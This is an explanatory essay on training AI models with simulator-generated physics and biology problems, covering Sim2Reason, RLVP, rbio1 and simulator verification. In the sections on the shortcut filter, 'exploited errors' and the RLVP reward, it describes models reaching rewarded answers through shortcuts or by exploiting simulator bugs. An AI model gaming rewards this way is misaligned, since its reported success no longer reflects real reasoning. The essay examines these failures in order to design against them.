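# Can simulator-generated data teach AI reliable scientific reasoning?

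## Why train on simulators, and what a simulator can add

A simulator is a program that computes how a physical, chemical or biological system behaves from coded laws and given starting conditions. Engineers use simulators to see how air flows round a car or how a power grid responds to a fault. AI researchers also use them to produce simulator-generated data, which are training examples whose answers come from a simulator's output. The simulator computes the answer to a science problem, another program puts the problem into words, and an AI model trains on thousands of such pairs. Researchers like this method because good human-written science problems are scarce. The risk is that each answer is only as good as the code that computed it, so a model that learns a simulator thoroughly may learn slightly incorrect physics.

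The AI models here are mostly language models, programs that predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text, equal to about 0.8 of an English word. Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) until it predicts an enormous body of text well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Prediction is usually measured by the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text that the model has not seen, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

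Further training turns this predictor into a model that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces many answers to one question, a program called the reward checker scores each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. RLVR doesn't require worked solutions, but it does require questions whose answers a program can check. The model learns from differences in reward between its attempts, so it learns almost nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

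### The data wall

Pretraining takes so much text that researchers have tried to estimate how much exists. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecasts that if trends continued, language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval). People call this prospect the data wall, meaning the point at which there is too little good human-made training data for further progress, in general or in one field.

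In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. Other work showed that models can go through the same data several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The date also depends on how developers use a fixed computing budget. They can train a large model on less text, or a smaller model on more text, and the smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times the text that gives the best performance for the budget, and would run out by 2025 if they used a hundred times.

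Elon Musk declared in January 2025 that human data had been exhausted (Fortune, 2025). *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the trade in training data from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, treats the good public text as largely used up. The published numbers are less dramatic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder, which is about a ninth of Epoch's central estimate and a third of its lowest. That is only one company's model, though, and other developers may use far more.

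Pretraining has not visibly slowed either. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) bases its conclusion on the same measurements. These measurements are limited as evidence about data, because they don't show whether more text, better text or better algorithms lowered the loss. OpenAI also measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which may not track how well the models predict chemistry or physics.

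Data seems to matter a great deal, at least at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every pairing of one year's public training recipe and one year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that larger models may depend less on careful curation. They also leave open whether synthetic data can replace new human text when the supply runs out, though they see no particular reason to think it can't.

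It seems reasonable to conclude that the data wall had not stopped progress by the end of 2026, and that this doesn't refute Epoch's forecast, which was about the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find ways around the shortage, including synthetic data, but noted in 2024 that text from AI models had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

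### The shortage of science problems

The total amount of text doesn't show how unevenly it is distributed. Stan (2026) reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content. Scientific problems with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning relies on, are even scarcer.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems among the things that reinforcement learning teaches. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Models can therefore fall behind in a field that lacks enough questions for reinforcement learning, even while general text is still plentiful.

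Advocates of simulators cite a figure about DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 whose developers used about 800,000 question-answer pairs. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* that under 1% of those pairs involved "STEM topics". They must mean science and engineering without mathematics, because they name mathematics as the field where pairs are plentiful. That leaves fewer than 8,000 pairs for physics, chemistry, biology and engineering together. They blame this shortage for poor results on standard physics tests, which is plausible, although the count alone cannot establish it.

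The figure is also nearly two years old, and companies have since spent heavily on filling such gaps with human labour. 虎嗅 reports that a single record of a complicated task across several software tools can cost around 10,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 dollars), and that one firm, Handshake AI, employs about 800 experts full time. Simulators are economically attractive at these prices because, once somebody has built the question generator, each additional problem takes only a little computing time.

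Quantity may be the weaker half of the argument, however. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose Sim2Reason system turns random mechanical scenes into physics questions, trained most of their models on only about 6,400 distinct questions, no more in order of magnitude than the DeepSeek-R1 data they considered too small. Their generator gives them control over the questions, whereas internet questions come in whatever mixture their writers produced. It can change one mass in a pulley system and keep everything else the same, or produce a hundred problems on a topic that textbooks cover with three. It can also report quantities that people rarely write down, such as the force on each body at each instant.

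### Simulator output and model-written text

"Synthetic data" covers both simulator output and text that one language model writes for another to train on. The two differ in where the answer comes from. A language model that writes a physics problem and its solution draws on patterns in the text it was trained on, and a wrong solution can look just like a right one. A simulator computes its answer from coded equations, and anyone with the code can rerun it and read or dispute the equations. A language model may still phrase the question, and the example counts as simulator-generated as long as the answer comes from the simulator.

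In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) use the term "simulation trace" for the output of a run, which records how the simulated system behaves over time. They prefer simulation to solving an equation directly, arguing that an equation always returns the same result while training needs variety. This contrast is too sharp for physics, because a physics engine also solves equations and will generally produce the same trace from the same scene and settings. The variety comes from the range of scenes that people or their scene generators put in.

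Critics of synthetic data often cite model collapse, the decline that follows when developers train successive models on text that earlier models wrote. Each model learns its predecessors' mistakes, so factual and logical errors accumulate (姚, 2026, *大模型竞争进入下半场*), and the models drift further from what people know. A simulator avoids this loop. Training a model on its output doesn't change its code, so its errors stay the same over time.

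RLVR complicates this slightly, because the answers it reinforces do come from the model in training. The reward checker prevents a closed loop by rewarding an answer only if it agrees with a value that the model had no part in producing. A drawback of fixed errors is that more data only repeats them. A simulator with a wrong friction law makes the same mistake in every problem that involves friction, whereas careless mistakes by many human authors partly cancel out.

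### What the computation adds

Everything a simulator prints follows from its code and its inputs. A standard measure of information makes this exact. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(D)$ of a body of data $D$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a simulator with code $S$ produced $D$ from inputs $x$ (the starting conditions and any random numbers), then

$$K(D) \le |S| + |x| + c,$$

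where the bars denote length and $c$ is a small constant. A million traces thus contain no more information, in this sense, than the program and the list of starting conditions. A simulator that leaves out air resistance will drop a feather and a hammer side by side in every scene, and no number of scenes will bring the air back. Running a simulator adds no new facts about nature.

A simulator adds consequences of known laws that nobody had worked out or written down. For example, Newton's law of gravitation determines where three bodies with given masses, positions and velocities will be in a year, but no general textbook formula gives the answer, so it has to be computed step by step. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the result. But real learners, including people, have limited computing power, so a computed consequence can be as new to them as a measurement.

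Games show how useful such consequences can be. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started from the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and beat leading programs in all three. The rules already determined which moves were good, and self-play made that knowledge usable. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show a limitation of Kolmogorov complexity. The program that generated AlphaZero's output is short, but the trained network is vastly larger because it stores what the program learned along the way. Games are a favorable case for simulators because their rules can be coded exactly. AlphaZero could therefore never learn a false fact about chess from its own practice, whereas the coded laws in a physics engine are approximations.

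Cowsik, Dolev and their co-workers removed even the rules of a game. They started two small networks from random parameters. One, the generator, wrote short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. The other, the learner, trained to predict the bytes that those programs printed. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that moved the learner further in the direction of its recent progress. They had first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but saw that a program could then score well by printing random bytes, which contain nothing to learn.

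They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its loss fell steadily as they used more computing power for self-play, at a rate comparable to that of models trained directly on such material, except on DNA. Random programs in the same language helped far less. The networks were tiny by current standards, with under 25 million parameters. The researchers also used some natural text and DNA to choose training settings, so the method was not entirely separate from real data.

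A comparable rate is also not a comparable level, and their explanation of the result makes clear why. They split the loss $L$ into parts:

$$L = L_0 + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,F^{-\beta} + g\,U^{-\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the amount of universal structure in the training data (copying, recursion, nested patterns), and $F$ is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about the particular world that produced the text. The remaining letters are constants. Self-play increases only $U$, and the term with $F$ remains a fixed penalty that no amount of computing removes. Cowsik and colleagues write that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world", and Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), reporting the university's announcement in November, included the same warning.

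A scientific simulator falls somewhere between this experiment and a library. Its programmers did put facts in, such as the strength of gravity or a measured friction coefficient, and a model trained on the output can learn them. Longer runs yield more consequences of the same facts. If the facts are right and the equations good enough, those consequences may be what a learner lacks. If the facts or equations are wrong, the simulator works out the consequences of the mistake too. The trained model can then go wrong in two ways. An inherited error is a simulator error that the model reproduces because its training answers contained it. An exploited error is a simulator error that the model learns to seek out during reinforcement learning because it earns reward.

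## Turning a simulator into questions, answers and rewards

A physics engine runs forwards in time and outputs a long table of approximate numbers, giving the position, speed and acceleration of every body at every instant. Many exam problems instead require working backwards from an effect to its cause, or giving a formula. Sim2Reason, a pipeline released in April 2026 by Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the computing company Lambda, turns these tables into exam problems.

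Sim2Reason began with a simpler idea, letting the model call the simulator as a tool. This went badly because the models often wrote simulation code that didn't run or got the physics wrong. In the final method, the model never uses the simulator and sees only the finished questions.

### Building and running a scene

The pipeline describes each scene in a domain-specific language, a small notation made for one purpose. Its smallest unit is the body, a single object such as a block, a pulley or a rocket. Each of the 14 types of body has parameters that the program can randomise (such as a sphere's radius and mass), a fragment of simulator code, and a template sentence that describes the body in English.

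Joining bodies at random would produce nonsense, since a block can sit on a prism but not the other way round. The researchers therefore designed entities, which are groups of bodies in a sensible arrangement, such as a block hanging over a fixed pulley. Each entity has marked points where it can connect to others. The program picks entities at random, connects them at these points, and joins their code fragments into a scene that the simulator can run. It also joins their template sentences, so the English description matches the code as long as each template matches its fragment.

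The program varies only the parameters that affect the motion. On their project page, Prabhudesai and colleagues give the length of a pulley string as an example of a parameter not worth varying, because two scenes that differ only in string length pose the same problem. The mass on the end of the string does matter. A person has to make these judgements once for each entity, and they supply most of the human knowledge in the pipeline. To test how hard it would be to widen the coverage, the team gave an AI agent three exam problems that the existing entities couldn't express. The agent produced a working scene for only one of them when it wrote raw simulator code, but for all three, with minor corrections, when it wrote new entities. Three problems is a tiny sample, but it is plausible that writing new entities works better.

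The scenes run in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics. At each time step the pipeline records each mass's motion, momentum, energy and net force, the contact and friction forces, and each string's tension and length. The team added some physics of its own, including rockets that lose mass as they burn fuel, gravity between bodies, and collisions with an adjustable bounce. These additions need their own checks, because MuJoCo's long record of use isn't evidence that they are correct.

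Some recordings go wrong partway through. A block may slide off its plane or run into a pulley, and the English description doesn't mention either event. Such accidents show up as a spike in acceleration, so the pipeline slides a window along the recorded accelerations $a_t, \dots, a_{t+w}$ of a body, computes their mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and cuts the recording at time $t$ if

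$$\max_{t \le i \le t+w} |a_i - \mu_t| \ \ge\ k\,\sigma_t, \qquad k = 5.$$

Questions come only from the part before the cut. A smaller $k$ would trigger the cut more easily, but $k = 5$ leaves ordinary motion alone, because a steady oscillation never strays more than about 1.4 standard deviations from its mean over a full cycle.

This rule works only if the window is long enough. Among $n$ readings, a single outlier can lie at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so with $k = 5$ a window of fewer than 26 readings would never trigger a cut. The rule also fails under constant acceleration, the most common case in school mechanics. There $\sigma_t$ is zero, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, and the rule as written would cut a valid recording, so the code needs a small minimum value for $\sigma_t$. The rule also reacts to any sudden jolt, including a collision that the question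 is about. Sim2Reason produces collision problems, so its code presumably treats those scenes differently.

### From recording to question

To write a question, the program picks a body, a recorded quantity and a time at random and puts them into a template that follows the description of the scene. In an example from an early draft by Prabhudesai and colleagues, several bodies slide and collide on a smooth level table, including two 1 kg blocks joined by a spring. The task is to find the velocity of the second of these blocks after 5.44 seconds, which the simulator recorded as 0.8802 m/s. A language model answered 0.88 m/s in one attempt and 1.71 m/s in another.

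That is a numeric question, the kind the team used for its main training runs. The program can turn the same recording into a reverse question by hiding one parameter and giving the outcome, such as "What is the mass of block A if its velocity after 3 seconds is 5 m/s?" It can also write a symbolic question by replacing every number with a letter, so the answer is a formula.

### The shortcut filter

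A model can answer a question correctly by taking a shortcut, meaning wrong or oversimplified reasoning that still gives the rewarded answer. For example, it might ignore part of the scene or treat two moving bodies as one. Reinforcement learning would strengthen the shortcut because the reward depends only on the final number.

Sim2Reason changes each scene and reruns the simulation to find questions that a model could answer without understanding part of the scene. The program deletes one entity at a time, provided that the remaining entities still connect, and makes other versions by replacing one of the joints with rigid glue. If any altered version gives the same answer as the original, the program discards the question. This removes about 15% of the questions, and it mattered a good deal for the later exam results.

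The researchers illustrate the problem with a block on a movable wedge, where a weak model may treat the pair as a single body. A simplified version with numbers shows how the filter behaves. A wedge of mass $M$ stands on a frictionless floor, a block of mass $m$ sits on its frictionless sloping face at an angle $\alpha$, and a horizontal force $F$ pushes the wedge from behind, with the sloping face in front. If the wedge accelerates at $A$, its face presses on the block with a force $N = m(g\cos\alpha + A\sin\alpha)$. The block presses back equally hard, and the horizontal part of that force holds the wedge back, so $F - N\sin\alpha = MA$. Solving for $A$ gives

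$$A = \frac{F - mg\sin\alpha\cos\alpha}{M + m\sin^2\alpha}.$$

With the block glued to the wedge, the answer is simply $F/(M+m)$.

Suppose a 20-newton force pushes a 4 kg wedge with a 1 kg block on its 30° slope. The wedge accelerates at 3.71 m/s² if the block can slide and at 4.00 m/s² if it is glued in place. The answers differ, so the filter keeps the question. With a push of 28.3 newtons, both versions give 5.66 m/s², because the wedge accelerates just fast enough for the block to stay where it is on the slope. A model that didn't account for sliding would still get the right answer, so the filter discards this question.

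The difficult cases lie in between. A push of 23 newtons gives 4.41 m/s² for the real system and 4.60 m/s² for the glued one. A filter that looked for exact equality would keep this question, but the answers differ by only 4%, and Sim2Reason rewards any answer within 5% of the recorded value. In this example, the glued answer would earn the reward for every push between about 22 and 40 newtons. A builder should therefore treat two answers as the same whenever the reward checker would accept one in place of the other.

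The filter has other gaps. It tries only deleting or gluing parts, one change at a time, so it would miss a model that ignores the mass of a pulley wheel, or one that makes two mistakes that cancel. It also throws away some good questions. For example, working out that the block stays put at 28.3 newtons takes some real physics. Losing such questions matters little when a replacement takes a moment to compute, but it would matter more with a simulator that takes hours to run.

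### The 5% reward

The reward checker gives 1 if the model's final number is within 5% of the recorded value, and 0 otherwise. This 5% margin is the reward tolerance. In the spring example, anything from 0.836 to 0.924 m/s would pass. The early draft described the reward as exact correctness, but almost certainly didn't mean this literally, since an exact check would treat 0.88 and 0.8802 as different answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues justify the tolerance on the grounds that the simulator itself makes numerical approximations.

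The reward doesn't go into training as it stands. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the training program converts the rewards $R_i$ into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With four right answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. With one right out of eight, they are about +2.65 and −0.38. A right answer is therefore reinforced most strongly when right answers are rare, even if it came from a shortcut.

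The algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

averaged over questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which keeps one batch of questions from changing the model too much.

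A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has a standard deviation of zero, so Sim2Reason drops the question and draws new ones until the batch is full. This can remove many questions. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, answered only about 5% of the simulated questions correctly before training. If its chance had been 5% on each question, about two thirds of the groups of eight would have contained no right answer. The model therefore trains only on questions it solves in some attempts but not all, and these may differ considerably from the full range that the builder chose.

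### Three other designs

*Synthetic Physics as Supervision* used no reward in its main stage, which trained Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads images as well as text, by supervised fine-tuning on 14,597 simulated scenes of solid bodies and fluids. A program read the answers from the simulator's internal state and wrote them out as free text, with no human labelling. The whole pipeline cost under 30 dollars in rented computing. A later stage added reinforcement learning with rewards from the simulator.

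This design is the simplest to build, but it needs the most accurate answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the simulator's answer, including any small error in it. The picture must also agree with the recorded state. A bare answer contains no reasoning, so Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 200,000 question-answer pairs with worked solutions from stronger OpenAI models, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. Their model got worse at olympiad problems after this training, perhaps because it had moved too far from its starting point.

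Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, which they shorten to RLVP, trained models to write simulators. The model receives a partial differential equation, the kind of equation that describes how heat spreads or water flows, and writes a program to solve it. Untrained models mostly wrote programs that failed, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on examples drawn from 71 standard solution methods for eight families of equations. Then they ran each new program on hidden test cases with varying grids, parameters and starting conditions, and scored it by

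$$R = V \cdot e^{-L_{\text{traj}}/0.05} \cdot e^{-L_{\text{phys}}/2}.$$

The factor $V$ is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. $L_{\text{traj}}$ is the size of the difference between the program's solution and a hidden reference solution, over all of space and time, divided by the size of the reference. An error of 1% gives a factor of 0.82, 5% gives 0.37 and 10% gives 0.14. $L_{\text{phys}}$ is the size of the difference between the program's residual and the reference's, as a fraction of the reference's. The residual is what remains when one puts the solution back into the equation, and it is zero for a perfect solution.

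A solution that is zero everywhere satisfies many equations exactly, so a reward based only on a small residual would favour it. The RLVP formula prevents this by comparing residuals with the reference and multiplying the factors. It gives the zero solution an accuracy factor of $e^{-20}$, which is practically zero.

Cai and colleagues also show that the exponential score is a pass-or-fail test in disguise. Suppose nobody knows the right tolerance $\epsilon$, and it follows an exponential distribution with mean $T$. The chance that an error $L$ passes is then

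$$P(\epsilon \ge L) = e^{-L/T},$$

which is exactly the score. The choice of 0.05 for $T$ therefore amounts to an average tolerance of 5%, with stricter values more likely than looser ones.

The reference solution must be very accurate. If it is off by 1%, a program that solves the equation perfectly scores at most 0.82 on accuracy, while one that makes the same errors as the reference can score 1. Cai and colleagues checked their example solvers against problems with known solutions and against finer grids, but accuracy is still scored against the reference.

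Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, moved further from exact answers. Their questions concern gene knockdown, a laboratory technique that reduces the activity of one gene. A typical yes-or-no question is whether knocking down the gene AARS in liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. When an experimental result is available, the reward is 1 if the answer matches it and 0 if not. Experiments are slow and expensive, so for other questions the reward is a probability from a small neural network, which was trained on experiments in three types of cell and predicted the results for a fourth.

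This network is a statistical fit to experiments, not a program that works from coded laws, and it will sometimes be wrong in ways that a finer grid or smaller time step can't expose. Using its probabilities as rewards expresses this doubt, but group-relative training largely removes it. If the network gives an effect a 51% chance, "yes" gets a reward of 0.51 and "no", on the natural reading, gets 0.49. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these rewards into exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The doubt remains only to the extent that other rewards vary within the group, as they can in rbio1, which adds small rewards for correct formatting and for mentioning the genes.

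Istrate and colleagues also tried rewards from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. One version counted how many of the database's keywords appeared in the model's reasoning, so the model could earn rewards for mentioning relevant facts even if its answer was wrong. These rewards helped most at the start of training, before the rewards from experiments or the network. In *Reasoning with cells*, its own account of rbio1, Biohub acknowledges that training on "soft" outcomes risks producing an inaccurate model, but notes that rbio1 beat several ordinary language models. That is reassuring about rbio1's general ability, but it doesn't show whether the model copied the network's mistakes.

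### Choices for the builder

Numeric questions are a sensible default because they can use any recorded quantity and need only a simple checker. In Sim2Reason's comparison, on its smallest model, they also helped far more than the other types. Reverse questions exercise the kind of inference that scientists do, but they may have no single answer. Suppose a wedge moves only because a block slides down it. The wedge accelerates at 1.00 m/s² if its slope is 30°, but also if its slope is 54.2°. A model asked for the angle could correctly answer 54.2° and get no reward because the recorded scene used 30°. A checker can handle this by rerunning the scene with the model's answer and comparing the outcomes, which requires one simulation per attempt. Other parameters can't be inferred because they don't affect the outcome. For example, nobody can infer a stone's mass from its speed as it falls in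 a vacuum.

The answers to symbolic questions are the hardest to guess, and each question covers a whole family of scenes. But a simulator doesn't produce formulas. A checker can put the scene's numbers into the model's formula and compare the result with the recording. It should do this for several sets of numbers, because a wrong formula can agree by accident at one of them, as the glued-wedge formula does at 28.3 newtons. Many scenes, such as a long chain of collisions, have no simple formula.

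The sampling range, the span of values from which the program draws its parameters, determines how much variety the model sees. A wide range makes it harder to succeed by memorising, which is why RLVP varied the grids and starting conditions. But a wide range also reaches conditions where the simulator is unreliable, and it may produce many questions that are impossibly hard or trivial for the model in training. A narrow range is safer but teaches less. I would start with the range over which someone has checked the simulator, then look at which questions remain after filtering and resampling, because the model learns from those.

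​

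## Checking the simulator before using its answers

A simulator prints an answer whether or not the answer is right. Engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained language models on simulators, because they rely on computed results when they approve aircraft and reactors, and they have settled on an order of work. They first state what the computation is for. Then comes verification, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. They calibrate the simulator by adjusting its unknown constants until it fits some measurements. Finally they validate it by comparing it with other measurements, to see whether the equations describe the world well enough for the stated use. (A "validation set" in machine learning is something else, a batch of examples that developers hold back while they tune a model.)

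### What the answer should match

Suppose a table-tennis ball falls from rest for one second. The answer to an exam question with the instruction "neglect air resistance" is $\tfrac12 g t^2 = 4.905$ m, with $g = 9.81$ m/s². A real ball dropped in air will fall about 4.14 m. Both answers are right, but they answer different questions, so the builder of a training set has to decide which one the simulator should answer.

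Most of Sim2Reason's problems are exam-style. They specify smooth tables and fixed pulleys, and the right answer follows from those idealisations. An accurate solution of the idealised problem is enough to check it, while a laboratory experiment would be a poor check because real tables have friction. For the gene-knockdown questions in rbio1, only an experiment can settle the answer.

The same code can be judged right or wrong depending on whether it is checked against measurements or textbook problems. MuJoCo lets bodies in contact press slightly into each other. Real bodies also deform, so some softness might bring a simulation closer to a measurement. But textbook blocks are rigid, so for an exam question the softness is an error.

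Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, recommend writing down the model's purpose, the outputs that matter, and the conditions for each check. Their running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Researchers verify it on simple ice sheets with known solutions, calibrate it on the glacier's surface speed, validate it on changes at the glacier's edge over the last decade, and then use it to forecast the ice lost by 2100. At each stage, the conditions get more complicated and the data get scarcer. Similarly, the builder of a question generator might check it on single sliding blocks and then use it for chains of collisions.

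Simulator inputs need checking too. Neykova and Groen (2024), in *Model Input Verification of Large Scale Simulations*, cite NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in the Martian atmosphere in 1999 because part of the ground software used the wrong unit. Their tool tests input files against written rules, such as that populations can't be negative and must add up to the simulated total. It checked 12,000 files in 140 seconds. For a question generator, the most useful rule is probably that every number in the English text must match the scene file in value and unit.

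### Verifying the code

The easiest way to test a simulator is to run a problem with a known exact answer. Examples include free fall and the block on the movable wedge, where a 20-newton push on the 4 kg wedge should produce an acceleration of 3.71 m/s². A builder can run dozens of these textbook cases in a few minutes.

Exact solutions are rare, though, and they tend to exercise only the simplest parts of the code. Programmers get round this by choosing the answer first, a technique known as the method of manufactured solutions. Take a simulator with air resistance, in which a falling ball accelerates at $g(1 - v^2/v_t^2)$, where $v_t$ is the ball's terminal speed. Now pick any smooth motion, such as $y = t^3$, even though no ball would ever move that way. Its speed is $3t^2$ and its acceleration is $6t$, so the equation balances only if an extra term makes up the difference:

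$$s(t) = 6t - g + \frac{9\,g\,t^4}{v_t^2}.$$

The programmer adds $s(t)$ to the code, runs it and compares the output with $t^3$. If the output approaches $t^3$ at the expected rate as the time step shrinks, the code handles drag as intended. If the code has $v$ where the equation has $v^2$, the output will converge to a different curve. The test can't show whether real drag grows with the square of the speed.

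Bugs can survive for years in widely used engines if they affect only unusual shapes. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated robot tests in which a robot placed a can in a basket and the can then shot out. In one run, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single step, with no part of the robot touching it. They traced the fault to PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. Its distance routine treated triangles smaller than about 1.7 cm² as having no area, and the triangles that make up a thin basket wall are smaller than that. The engine therefore calculated that the can overlapped the wall by about two centimetres when the two weren't touching, and it pushed them apart in one step.

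Zhou and colleagues confirmed this with a code verification test on the routine alone. Given the recorded positions of 20 false contacts, the routine reproduced all 20. With the much smaller threshold from a later PhysX version, it reproduced none of them, and four real contacts kept their depth. In a separate test, the researchers placed the can in the basket at 300 positions. PhysX threw it out 91% of the time with the benchmark's settings. With more solver iterations, it still threw the can out 90% of the time, at about twice the speed. MuJoCo threw the can in 5% of positions with its default settings, but in 42% after the researchers made its contacts respond faster. With the PhysX fix, an unchanged robot-control model succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89.

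### Verifying the solution

Correct code still gives approximate answers, because it moves through time in steps. Most robotics engines use semi-implicit Euler integration, which updates the velocity first and then moves the body at the new velocity:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + g h, \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + h\,v_{n+1},$$

where $h$ is the length of the step. After $N$ steps, covering a time $T = Nh$, a body falling from rest has travelled

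$$y = g h^2\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2} = \tfrac12 g T^2 + \tfrac12 g T h.$$

The first term is the exact distance and the second is the error. For a fall of one second the results are:

| Step | Computed distance | Excess over 4.905 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 4.92462 m | 0.40% |
| 2 ms | 4.91481 m | 0.20% |
| 1 ms | 4.90991 m | 0.10% |

In most scenes nobody knows the exact answer, so the error has to be estimated from the runs themselves. Call the results $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ from the finest step to the coarsest, with each step $r$ times the one before. If the error shrinks in proportion to $h^p$, the observed order of convergence is

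$$p = \frac{\ln\!\big[(f_3 - f_2)/(f_2 - f_1)\big]}{\ln r} = \frac{\ln(0.00981/0.00490)}{\ln 2} \approx 1.$$

Theory also gives order 1 for this method. An observed order well below the theoretical one suggests a bug or a step that is still too coarse. With $p$ known, Richardson extrapolation estimates what the program would print if the step could shrink to zero:

$$f_0 \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^p - 1} = 4.90991 - 0.00490 \approx 4.905 \text{ m}.$$

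The grid convergence index turns the same difference into an error band. Roache proposed it in *Perspective* (1994) so that people who simulate fluids could report refinement tests on a common scale. It is

$$\mathrm{GCI} = \frac{F_s}{r^p - 1}\left|\frac{f_1 - f_2}{f_1}\right| = 1.25 \times \frac{0.00490}{4.90991} \approx 0.12\%.$$

The safety factor $F_s$ is 1.25 when the order comes from three or more runs and 3 when there are only two. Here the true error on the finest step is 0.10%, which is within the band.

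Harder problems may not converge at the expected rate. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the NPARC Alliance, a NASA-hosted group that maintains flow-simulation software, works through an example that calculates the pressure an air inlet recovers. The method should converge with order 2, but the three runs gave an order of 1.79, probably because of shock waves, an uneven grid and other factors. The grid convergence index was still only 0.10%.

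The relative error in the falling-ball case is $h/T$. With a 1 ms step, it is 0.1% after one second but 5% after 20 ms, when the ball has fallen only 2 mm. A 5% error would use up all of Sim2Reason's reward tolerance, so a generator that picks question times at random should avoid the first moments of a recording.

Collisions are harder to check. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the grids are already fine enough for the error to shrink in a regular way. Many engines register a collision only at the end of a step, so the computed moment of impact can be off by up to a step, and the error may rise and fall as the step shrinks. If $f_3 - f_2$ and $f_2 - f_1$ have opposite signs, the formula for $p$ requires the logarithm of a negative number. In a long chain of collisions, small differences can also grow until two runs of the same scene give very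 different results. It is sensible to run a sample of each type of scene at three step lengths and throw out any question whose answer doesn't settle to well within the reward tolerance. With steps of 4, 2 and 1 ms, this takes 1.75 times as much compute as the finest run alone.

### The error that a smaller step leaves behind

The airless simulator passes every test so far, but it is wrong about the real ball. A standard table-tennis ball weighs 2.7 g and is 40 mm across. The air resists it with a force $\tfrac12 \rho C_d A v^2$, where $\rho$ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), $A$ is the ball's cross-section and $C_d$ is the drag coefficient, here taken as 0.45, a typical value for a smooth sphere at these speeds. The ball stops accelerating when this force equals its weight, at a terminal speed $v_t$ near 8.8 m/s. Solving the equation of motion gives

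$$y(t) = \frac{v_t^2}{g}\,\ln\cosh\!\left(\frac{g t}{v_t}\right),$$

which is about 4.14 m after one second. The simulator's 4.905 m is about 18.5% too high. Choosing a drag coefficient of 0.4 or 0.5 would make that about 17% or 20%.

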